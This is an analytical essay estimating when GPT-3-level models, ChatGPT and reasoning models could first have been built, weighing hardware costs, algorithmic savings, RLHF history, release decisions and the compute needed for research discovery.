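Lack of computing power ruled out GPT-2 until about 2005. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, would have needed about 60 years to train it. From 2005 a government or a very large company could have trained it, provided it also obtained the text. Universities and small companies had to wait for cheaper hardware. By 2012 they could have bought 260 gaming cards for about $130,000 at the launch price, and the supercomputer Titan could have trained the model over a weekend. So for at least seven years before 2019, the hardware was available and affordable, but researchers lacked the transformer, the rest of the recipe and any reason to think that such a model was worth training.

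GPT-3 could not have been trained in 2005 at any realistic price. In 2012 the graphics cards would have cost about $40 million, plus the cost of the computers, network and electricity. A large technology company could have paid for this, and later training methods would have lowered the cost by getting similar performance from less compute. A search company could probably also have gathered the 300 billion tokens of text. Doubt about the result was a bigger obstacle than money or data, because $40 million, though a small sum for such a company, was an enormous amount to spend on an experiment whose outcome nobody could predict.

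Even a team convinced that the approach would work would have needed more graphics cards than Nvidia could supply to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012. It would also have needed several power stations and more text than most organisations could have collected. Only a government or one of the world's largest companies could have considered paying for this.

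## Could ChatGPT have been built in 2018?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on its GPT-3.5 model, on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the work on it. In December 2025 he told interviewers from the software company Cursor that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he compared this with nanoGPT, a small program for training language models that one person wrote in half a year and ran on one machine.

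TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute or team size. Schulman's claim is more modest. He assumes full hindsight, so he means the earliest date ChatGPT could feasibly have been built, not when anyone could have worked out how to build it. His claim also covers both a large language model and the further training that turned it into an assistant, which have very different costs.

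### A GPT-3-level model on the graphics cards of 2018

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 graphics cards in 14.8 days. The V100 had been on sale since 2017, so a company that could get enough of them could have trained GPT-3 in 2018 the same way OpenAI did two years later. But the run took about 3.5 million card-hours, so a few people with one machine would have needed a method that used far less compute.

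A rough estimate from early 2024 found that a GPT-3-level model by then needed 170 times less compute than OpenAI had used. A model counted as GPT-3-level if it scored about as well as GPT-3 on common benchmarks and users preferred it to GPT-3 about half the time. The estimate's author, who does not work in machine learning, guessed a range for each of five improvements, then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and multiplied the five values together.

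| Change since GPT-3 | Median saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Refinements to the transformer and its training | 2.5-fold |
| Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token | 2.5-fold |
| Methods that OpenAI had not published | 3.5-fold |
| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3-fold |
| Better selected text | 2.2-fold |

A 170th of GPT-3's compute is about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the run would have taken about 14,000 card-hours, or ten weeks on a machine with eight cards. OpenAI reached only 19.6% utilisation when it trained GPT-3 on V100s, and at that rate the run would have taken three and a half months on the same machine. If a V100 cost $3 an hour to rent, the run at 30% would have cost about $41,000.

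Memory would not have been a serious obstacle. A run of this size suits a model with about 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it with Adam takes about 63 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, and eight V100s together had at least 128 gigabytes. A mixture of experts has more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic, so it might have needed more GPUs.

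### What the cheap recipe borrows from later years

With hindsight, most of this recipe would have taken almost no extra work. Balancing model size against training text only requires choosing a ratio. GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from, and a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens should do slightly better with a third of the compute. The refinements to the transformer are small changes to the code. But researchers didn't find the better ratio until 2022, and some of the refinements came after GPT-3.

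Getting better text takes some labour as well as knowledge. One method is to have people rate documents for educational value, then train a simple program to find others like the highly rated ones. Rating 100,000 documents at one a minute, for €15 an hour, would cost about €25,000. This estimate leaves out the popular shortcut of training on text written by a stronger model, which a team in 2018 could not have used.

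The largest saving, a 3.5-fold gain from unpublished methods, is also the least certain. It is a guess, based partly on how far OpenAI seemed to be ahead of Google. Someone from OpenAI could perhaps have taken those methods back to 2018, but outsiders can't check how much they saved. Without them, the total saving falls from 170-fold to about 49-fold.

Several of the other savings come from small experiments. The refinements to the transformer saved a factor of six in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The author reduced this to 2.5 because such gains often shrink in larger models. Epoch AI's general rate of progress, about 2.3-fold a year, compounds to a factor of only 28 over the four years. One reader of the estimate was more sceptical and thought the gain since GPT-3 was about sixfold, excluding mixture of experts.

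The table shows how much the disagreement matters, with every V100 at 30% utilisation.

| Assumed saving | Compute needed | Time on 8 V100s | Time on 256 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 33 years | 1 year |
| 6-fold | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 years | 9 weeks |
| 28-fold | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | 14 months | 2 weeks |
| 49-fold | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 months | 8 days |
| 170-fold | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10 weeks | 2 days |

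A single machine would have been practical only if the saving was very large. With 256 cards, even the sceptic's sixfold saving would have been enough. Renting them at the same price would have cost about $1.2 million, which a small team with a rich employer could have afforded but a hobbyist could not.

Nobody had trained a GPT-3-level model this way when the estimate appeared, but Karpathy has done something similar for GPT-2. His program nanochat trains a complete chatbot with about 8,000 lines of code. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that the resulting model slightly outperforms GPT-2 after 12 hours of training on eight H100s. By January 2026, according to a Karpathy post that Willison (2026) quotes, he had cut this to about three hours and $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original training in 2019.

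Going by peak speeds, eight V100s could have done the same arithmetic in about a day. At an assumed 40% utilisation, Karpathy's run took around 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 30 times less than the 10²¹ that dynomight settled on for GPT-2. GPT-2's compute is so uncertain that the true saving could be anywhere from 5-fold to 70-fold. The 170-fold figure could still be right, since Karpathy deliberately keeps his program simple and some improvements save more in larger runs. But he had almost seven years of later research to draw on rather than four, so a 30-fold to 50-fold saving seems a safer assumption for GPT-3.

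Schulman's comparison with nanoGPT is weak. One person with one machine can now reproduce GPT-2, but GPT-2 is much weaker than GPT-3.5. Programs like nanoGPT are evidence that the code can be short, but not that GPT-3.5 could have been trained with little compute.

It is also uncertain how much compute GPT-3.5 needed. It finished training at the beginning of 2022 and was good at programming, which GPT-3 was not built for. The 170-fold estimate explicitly excluded GPT-3.5, and its author thought it highly unlikely that anyone could train the model behind the free version of ChatGPT with a similar reduction in hardware. If GPT-3.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3 and later methods reduced that by a factor of 28, the 256 cards would have needed about four and a half months. Schulman's imaginary team would also have known the methods discovered after early 2024, which would have shortened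 this time.

So Schulman's claim about the base model is plausible for a few skilled people with a few hundred graphics cards. But the same reasoning would apply as early as 2012. If the 170-fold saving were real, about 480 gaming cards of the kind used for AlexNet could have trained a GPT-3-level model in 90 days that year.

### The cost of human feedback

A base model only continues text. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told the podcaster Patel that such a model might respond to a question with more questions, so users had to write an elaborate prompt with examples. OpenAI used RLHF to make its models answer directly.

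Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed before the models that made it famous. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. That year Schulman also invented PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI later used for RLHF. In 2019 OpenAI used RLHF on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style, but when it was trained to summarise with 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the original text.

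InstructGPT followed in early 2022. OpenAI had trained this family of GPT-3 models to follow instructions, first on answers that people had written and then with RLHF. OpenAI measured the compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second sustained for a day. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, training on the written answers took another 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2% of GPT-3's compute. That figure excludes failed experiments and the work of about 40 contractors, who wrote and ranked answers.

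Those contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is better evidence for Schulman's view than the 170-fold estimate, because OpenAI actually trained the model. Training its base model took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight V100s could have done in three months without any of the later savings in compute. If the compute needed for the further training rises in proportion to model size, that training would have added less than two days. A small team with the recipe could therefore have built an assistant in 2018 that people liked better than GPT-3.

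But they would not have built ChatGPT. The contractors compared responses to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made, and GPT-3 had never learned to respond to requests. A small model that does what someone asks can easily beat one that knows far more but goes off topic. A small model would still have been much worse at the programming help that excited Schulman's team when they started building a chat assistant on GPT-3.5.

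### Would a small model have shown that RLHF was worthwhile?

Without hindsight, researchers could judge RLHF only by its effect on the models of the time. GPT-2 was large enough in principle, since it had slightly more parameters than the small InstructGPT. Experiments in 2019 showed that human feedback changed GPT-2's behaviour, but they tested narrow tasks, and a model that learned to copy sentences gave little reason to expect a general assistant.

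Schulman told Patel that with enough data you can get a weak model to do almost anything, but each skill may take a lot of work. A stronger model, he said, picks up the general idea, so the method looks better with larger models. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. The team corrected this with only about 30 examples, which also stopped the model from claiming many other abilities that weren't in the examples. A GPT-2-size model might have needed separate examples for each one.

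Patel also asked Schulman about a different kind of generalisation, in which training on code makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language. He asked whether finding no such benefit in a model the size of GPT-2 would settle the matter for GPT-4. Schulman thought it might not, because small models have to rely more on memorisation. A fair test of RLHF on a small model could likewise have understated its benefits, as a small test would have understated the transformer's.

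Schulman had invented PPO and worked at the company that made GPT-2, yet after GPT-2 he was not sure that language models would change everything. He moved his team to them only after GPT-3. This does not contradict what he said in 2025, since he was assuming hindsight. But his hesitation suggests that few people in 2019 would have bet on a chatbot, because he was one of the researchers best placed to do so.

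Another useful idea, switching from text completion to conversation, needed no compute. InstructGPT's labellers had to judge whether the model had completed a text helpfully, a task Schulman calls poorly defined for both the labellers and the model. Conversations were easier to judge because people already had a sense of what a helpful robot should be like, and the model behaved more consistently after OpenAI made the change.

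Carrying out the idea still took time. Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by adapting OpenAI's models. Schulman thought they could have come fairly close with access to GPT-3.5, but not by training once on human-written answers. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected or judged the model's own output. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would have designed each round sooner, but would still have had to wait for ordinary people to read and rank the answers.

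### Finished chatbots that companies held back

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It described Meena in 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed dropping recurrence in the transformer while he was at Google, told Ars Technica that ChatGPT's success could have come sooner, and he attributed some of the delay to Google's conservatism (interview reposted by Climateer Investing, 2024).

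Google's own statements support him. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that the company did not want to let people mass-produce text and images without controls. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he didn't think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that". The Associated Press statement is especially good evidence because he made it before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

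Mustafa Suleyman, who once worked at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI business, gives a similar account. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI* reports his recollection that internal sceptics, worries about safety and fear of damaging Google's search business held back the launch. After ChatGPT's success, according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, Google was in "code red" by December and its chief executive was moving whole departments onto AI. Within months, Google launched its own chatbot, Bard.

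Caution was only one reason for the delay. Uszkoreit's team saw the transformer's potential but did not foresee its role in products like ChatGPT, according to News Minimalist's *Former Google AI researcher reflects on ChatGPT's potential* (2024). Schulman remembers Google's early chatbots as good at conversation but meant mostly for fun. They could play a character, for example, but were not much use for reorganising code. If Google had released LaMDA when it announced it, the public would have had a chatbot about 18 months before ChatGPT, but probably a less useful one.

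OpenAI underestimated its chatbot too. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Schulman recalls that its early results were so impressive that people forgot about chat for a while. In the autumn the company decided to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on tools for particular fields, then changed its mind in November, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quotes. The day before the launch, OpenAI presented ChatGPT to a journalist as an incremental update to InstructGPT, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

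Release decisions therefore explain at most a year or two of the gap between 2018 and 2022, and probably less. Neither a lack of compute nor a missing technical idea causes this kind of delay. Some of it came from underestimating chatbots, which better foresight would have prevented. Some came from fear of causing harm or losing search revenue, and faster research would have done little about that, because executives would still have faced the same choice once the system was finished. But Google changed course far more quickly after a rival's release than after any research result. If faster research had given several companies the same system at about the same time, each would have had less reason to wait.

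Holding a product back can also slow the research that follows. By the time of Patel's interview, GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons had risen by about 100 Elo points since its release. Schulman attributed most of the gain to training done after the base model was finished. One way to improve that training, he said, is to repeatedly release a model and collect new data. A lab that keeps its chatbot private can collect far less of that data.

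Companies still choose to delay their own work. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work, and later wrote that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Faster researchers could shorten such a pause if the safety work is itself research, but not by much if the company is waiting for its rivals to accept the same limits.

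## Could reasoning models have come earlier?

Schulman's imaginary team of 2018 could have built a helpful assistant, but it would have answered without first writing out any reasoning. Reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024, write a chain of thought before they answer, and can notice a mistake in it and start again. Developers make these models by giving an ordinary language model further reinforcement learning, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

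Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, said in March 2025 that certain forms of reasoning AI could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach and algorithms (TechCrunch, *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived*). He was talking about game-playing programs, though TechCrunch initially implied that he meant models like o1 and later corrected its article. A few months after making that claim, he said that reasoning in language models could also have come earlier, but that adding it to GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing (Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*).

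### Poker programs that planned ahead

Before he joined OpenAI, Brown built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Research groups entered such programs in an annual competition, which Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs* became a contest to scale up models. A program worked out a strategy for the whole game in advance and then mostly looked up its moves. In 2015 the university's program, Claudico, lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands.

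Brown noticed that people think for a long time before a difficult decision, and wondered whether programs should too. Claudico's successor, Libratus, still prepared a strategy in advance, but during play it also calculated a better one for the situation it faced. In 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. Brown told Latent Space that in poker and two other games, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. The gain is very large, even though that comparison doesn't count the extra computing needed for each move.

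Chess programs had planned ahead for decades, but planning is harder in poker. A chess program can work out a good move from the position on the board. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Someone who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, and opponents fold, so a program can't consider its current hand alone. Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* presents new planning methods that handle hidden information and have theoretical guarantees. Progress was quick once he had the idea. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he recalls that the path to success became clear in early 2016, about a year before Libratus won.

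Libratus used about 15 million core-hours to develop its strategy (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) and 1,400 cores to play, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 with only 12,400 core-hours of preparation and 28 cores to play. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, says the improvements included a new, more efficient search algorithm. The preparation took eight days on one server with 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, and cost about $150, according to The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence*. "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Brown said in *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, an article from PSC, the supercomputing centre whose machine Libratus had used.

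Twenty years before Pluribus, someone could have found enough processors to prepare it. If poker programs slow down on old chips about as much as chess programs do, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would have taken about 340 years to do the job, and a thousand of them about four months. Memory would have been harder to find, because each Pentium would have needed half a gigabyte, far more than an ordinary PC had in the 1990s. By 2005, one sixty-fourth of the supercomputer BlueGene/L had as much memory as Pluribus's server.

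Twenty years may therefore be a slight overestimate for Pluribus itself. But planning ahead helped so much that a smaller program using it could probably have beaten its rivals on the same computers. A lack of ideas held back search in poker for at least a decade.

### Learning from correct answers

Reasoning in language depends much more on how capable the model is. Brown compares a weak model to a pigeon, which won't get better at chess even if it thinks for a thousand years. More thought also doesn't help with some questions. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he contrasted a Sudoku puzzle, where trying many possibilities helps, with naming the capital of Bhutan, which a person either knows or doesn't.

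The training method gives a more precise reason why a weak model would struggle. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, the model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm compared each attempt's score with the average of the 16, then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all 16 get the answer wrong, there is no difference to learn from. For a model that solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is

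chance = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% |

At the lowest success rate, the model would go through about 6,000 questions before it found one correct answer to learn from. Faster hardware would have produced answers more quickly, but a better base model makes a larger share of them correct. Properly testing the idea of reasoning therefore requires first training a base model with a lot of compute.

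A patient researcher could have trained GPT-2 on very easy problems, such as short sums, and gradually made them harder. This might have worked to some extent, but the result would have been a language model that was worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator.

Experience with older models fits Brown's view, though much of the evidence is informal. He recalls that people tried chain of thought on very small models and saw no benefit, but he says he hasn't measured how large a model must be before it helps. According to the conversation that The Transcript Desk published, nobody could combine a thousand GPT-3 queries into something much more intelligent than GPT-3 either.

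By 2022 some models were strong enough to benefit from extra attempts at a problem. Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, solved 33.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. When it generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, it solved 50.3%. Brown notes that such gains level off before 100 attempts. But a model that is right a third of the time gives reinforcement learning many correct solutions to reward, even if it almost never solves many of the problems.

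A model that improves little when asked to think longer may still be able to learn to reason. Epoch AI explains that the original GPT-4 gained little from such prompting, and that tree search, which had worked well in Go, improved language models only modestly. Reinforcement learning later improved their reasoning a great deal. The early failures with small models are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could have done for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

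An obvious way to test whether reasoning models could have come earlier is to apply reinforcement learning to a small model today, but a small model may still have had a lot of training. Training a network with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, about 90 times dynomight's figure for GPT-2 and more than a quarter of what GPT-3 took. The training text might also contain worked solutions by reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects this of Grok 3, whose non-reasoning version did well on a mathematics test.

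If such a model learned to reason, it would show that a small network is large enough to reason, but not that anyone could have taught GPT-2 to do it in 2019. A fairer test would start from a model trained only on text from before 2019, with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2.

### What was missing in 2015

Reasoning can look easy in hindsight because the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, is cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage for its model R1. Leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Patel told Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had earlier calculated how large a model 2012 gaming cards could train, that reasoning had seemed complicated but then took only about 1% of the compute.

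Besiroglu replied that building a reasoning model looks easy only in hindsight, and that in 2015 the task would have seemed insurmountable. Someone would first have had to train a model on tens of thousands of GPUs and solve new engineering problems with every tenfold increase in scale. They would have needed internet-scale text, perhaps tens of trillions of tokens. They would also have had to make the model fast, because reinforcement learning requires it to generate many long attempts, and few people would want a reasoning model that produces a couple of tokens a second.

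The hardware figures support him. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that a K40 graphics card ran at about 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At that speed, training GPT-3 in 90 days would have taken about 11,000 cards. GPT-4 would have taken about 350,000, even at the low estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP. Later training methods may have cut the compute needed for a GPT-3-level model by a factor of 30 to 50. With the same reduction, a GPT-4-level model would still have taken 7,000 to 12,000 cards.

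The rest of Besiroglu's list describes the reasoning models of 2025 better than it describes the weakest reasoning model that might have worked. GPT-3, for example, learned from only 300 billion tokens. Still, Patel accepted the main point about 2015, when researchers had no pretrained model to start from. He and his guests disagreed mainly about whether the next abilities will be as easy to add.

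In 2015, researchers lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Even after the transformer appeared, many specialists in reinforcement learning pursued other approaches. Brown told The Transcript Desk that the dominant one from 2017 to 2021 was to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero had learned board games from the rules alone. Erdil pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people tried this on mathematics without much success. A pretrained language model turned out to be a far better starting point. Researchers could have switched sooner, but they had few strong language models to switch to before GPT-3 in 2020.

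### Worth about ten times the compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much the method improved strong base models. It fits a curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, probably the base of o1, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude models range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

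For Claude, the gain came about equally from the training and from longer thinking at run time. The two gains multiply, so each was about threefold. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The estimates are rough because they rest on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also come from mathematics and science tests, which suit reasoning well. Epoch AI examined a wider range of benchmarks, and about a tenth of them showed essentially no improvement.

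Even a tenfold gain would not have done much for GPT-2. It would have been equivalent to raising its training compute to about 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of GPT-3's. Reasoning training might have made GPT-2 much better at a few simple tasks, but it would still have been weaker than GPT-3 overall. Brown's conclusion therefore seems mostly right even if he underestimates what reinforcement learning can do for a small model. The answer is less clear for GPT-3. A tenfold gain would have been equivalent to training it with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the lowest estimate for GPT-4, and might have produced a useful specialist in mathematics or programming.

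### The months after GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, Brown, then at Meta, still called it a big open question how a language model could use extra compute when answering (Imbue, *Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023). The methods for poker and Go worked only for those games.

OpenAI had started work on the problem much earlier. Brown remembers telling Ilya Sutskever in late 2021 that a general reasoning method would take a long time to find, and Sutskever replying that it might not be that hard. Brown learned later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning, with some success. The company therefore had the general idea before it had GPT-4, but it still needed many rounds of experiments. Brown told Latent Space that these became easier as the models grew faster and more capable.

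By October or November 2023, Brown considered the results conclusive. The preview of o1 came out ten or eleven months later. In between, OpenAI had to decide how much of its limited compute to take from other projects, and its researchers disagreed about how important the discovery was. One researcher who left for a competitor before the announcement told Brown that he had thought OpenAI was overestimating its importance. The competitor changed its whole research agenda after seeing o1.

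Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, while Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within a few months. Suppose a team with the full recipe would have needed five months once it had a suitable base model.

| Base model | Available | Reasoning model ready | Time saved |
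|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | January 2022 | June 2022 | 27 months |
| GPT-4, when it finished training | August 2022 | January 2023 | 20 months |
| GPT-4, when it came out | March 2023 | August 2023 | 13 months |

Minerva's scores make the first row plausible, but nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 was strong enough. Five months may also be too short, because the companies that followed OpenAI had better base models and knew from o1 that the method could work.

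Given the full recipe, a team inside OpenAI that started with GPT-4 would have saved at most about 20 months. Researchers who thought faster but didn't have the recipe might have saved six months to a year, partly by finding the method sooner and partly by recognising its importance as soon as it worked.

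## Does finding an idea itself take compute?

OpenAI needed about two years of experiments to get from the general idea behind reasoning models to conclusive results. People who think compute limits progress see this as the normal course of a discovery. Their best argument isn't that old machines were too slow for the final training run, which is often false. It is that old machines were too slow for the search:

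- Researchers always have more plausible ideas than they can pursue, and on paper the good ones look much like the bad ones.
- They can find out which ideas work only by training models.
- The best ideas help much only in large training runs, so small experiments miss them.

If all of this is true, cheap compute has to come before the discovery. Researchers who thought faster would have had more untested ideas, but they would still have had to wait for better hardware to test them.

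*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the milder claim that more compute lets researchers check more ideas. It also summarises "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, while breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could use more compute. On slow computers, the systems with built-in knowledge may well have looked like the better idea.

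### Judging ideas on paper

Researchers can judge some ideas without training anything. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 36 innovations that went into training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By the count in his appendix, 13 of them are more efficient ways to do the same calculation. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in blocks that fit into a GPU's small, fast memory, so the chip spends less time waiting for data. The result is mathematically the same, so researchers only have to time the calculation and don't need to train a large model to check its quality.

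Arithmetic can also show the value of a change that does alter the network. When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer runs several attention operations side by side, each with its own keys and values. In multi-query attention they share one set, so the store shrinks by a factor equal to the number of operations. A researcher can work out on paper that this saving will matter more for larger models and longer texts, and needs an experiment only to measure the effect on quality.

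Theory can't reliably predict how well most changes to what a network learns will work. Even people who have measured several improvements separately can't reliably predict their combined effect. In the experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the individual gains over the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold saving. So the claim that good and bad ideas can't be told apart without testing is mostly right for new architectures and training methods, though mostly not for the engineering that makes them run fast.

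### How much compute the experiments used

For each innovation, Barnett estimated discovery compute by adding up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The table groups his estimates by size.

| Compute in the published experiments | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | ZeRO, a way to divide the memory needed for training among many GPUs |
| Under 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 | The transformer; AdamW; rotary embeddings, a way to represent word order |
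| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 | FlashAttention |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | Removing duplicate lines from web text |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | Tensor parallelism |
| Over 10²³ | 7 | The 2022 rule for balancing model size and text; two innovations from DeepSeek |

Half of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2. The transformer's published experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than twice as much as training the big translation model alone. Eight K40 graphics cards, released in 2013, could have run all of these experiments in about two weeks. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet would have needed 15 months.

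These totals leave out failed attempts, unpublished early trials, and the earlier research that each innovation built on. Nobody knows how much compute those would add. If the full search for the transformer took a hundred times as much compute as the paper reports, eight K40s would have needed more than four years to do it, but 800 could have done it in two weeks. A large company could have run such a search by about 2013, but a typical university group could not.

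Barnett also asks how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit of GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Going by his appendix, only about a third could have been developed with both limits in place. That third includes the transformer, AdamW, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, which make up much of the design of a modern language model. Many of the innovations ruled out are methods for spreading a training run over hundreds or thousands of chips, which people with eight GPUs would not have needed.

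Recent discoveries have used more compute, however. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Perhaps researchers had already found the ideas that took little compute to test. Or perhaps they use whatever hardware they have, since the papers with the most hardware also report the most compute. Barnett's data can't separate these explanations, so the heavy compute use in recent discoveries is weak evidence that earlier ones needed a lot of compute.

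### Do the best ideas work only in large models?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson, Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, sorts innovations into compute-independent ones and compute-dependent ones, whose benefits depend on scale and which may even do harm in small models. The group estimated each innovation's compute-equivalent gain from published results, then tested some of the innovations on two small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means the innovation wasted compute.

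| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Test with 50 million parameters | Test with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier words | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
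| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concluded from this work that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

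The 99% figure seems to come from comparing the multipliers directly. Efficiency gains multiply, so comparing their logarithms is fairer. By that measure, the three large compute-dependent gains in the table make up 86–89% of the total, close to the 88% that the MIT group attributes to its own two scale-dependent changes. A few scale-dependent ideas still account for most of the measured gain, but less than 99% of it.

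But an idea that helps mainly at large scale doesn't necessarily take that much compute to find. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* itself says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. A commenter on the forum version of Josephson's essay argued that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a current frontier training run. Barnett's total for the transformer is of the same order of magnitude. The commenter conceded that these three may be unusual, because a single very large advance is easier to notice than a small one.

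Multi-query attention is a particularly weak example for the compute side. Josephson says its benefits were not apparent in 2019 because researchers tested it on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Yet the 2019 paper that introduced it reported that a small translation model generated each token about twelve times faster with it. Researchers could already see the benefit at that scale, but they had no reason to care about it.

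The group's own experiments also give less support than one would expect from the labels. Sparse attention wasted nearly half the compute in the smaller model and neither saved nor wasted much in the larger one, as the theory predicts. The larger model actually reached a lower loss with sparse attention than the baseline did (3.42 against 3.54), so by the paper's own definition the gain should be above 1. Either way, a researcher could have spotted the trend from two short runs, since training the baseline took less than two hours for the smaller model and about eight for the larger. The combined gain from the three compute-independent innovations fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger, although it should have stayed about the same.

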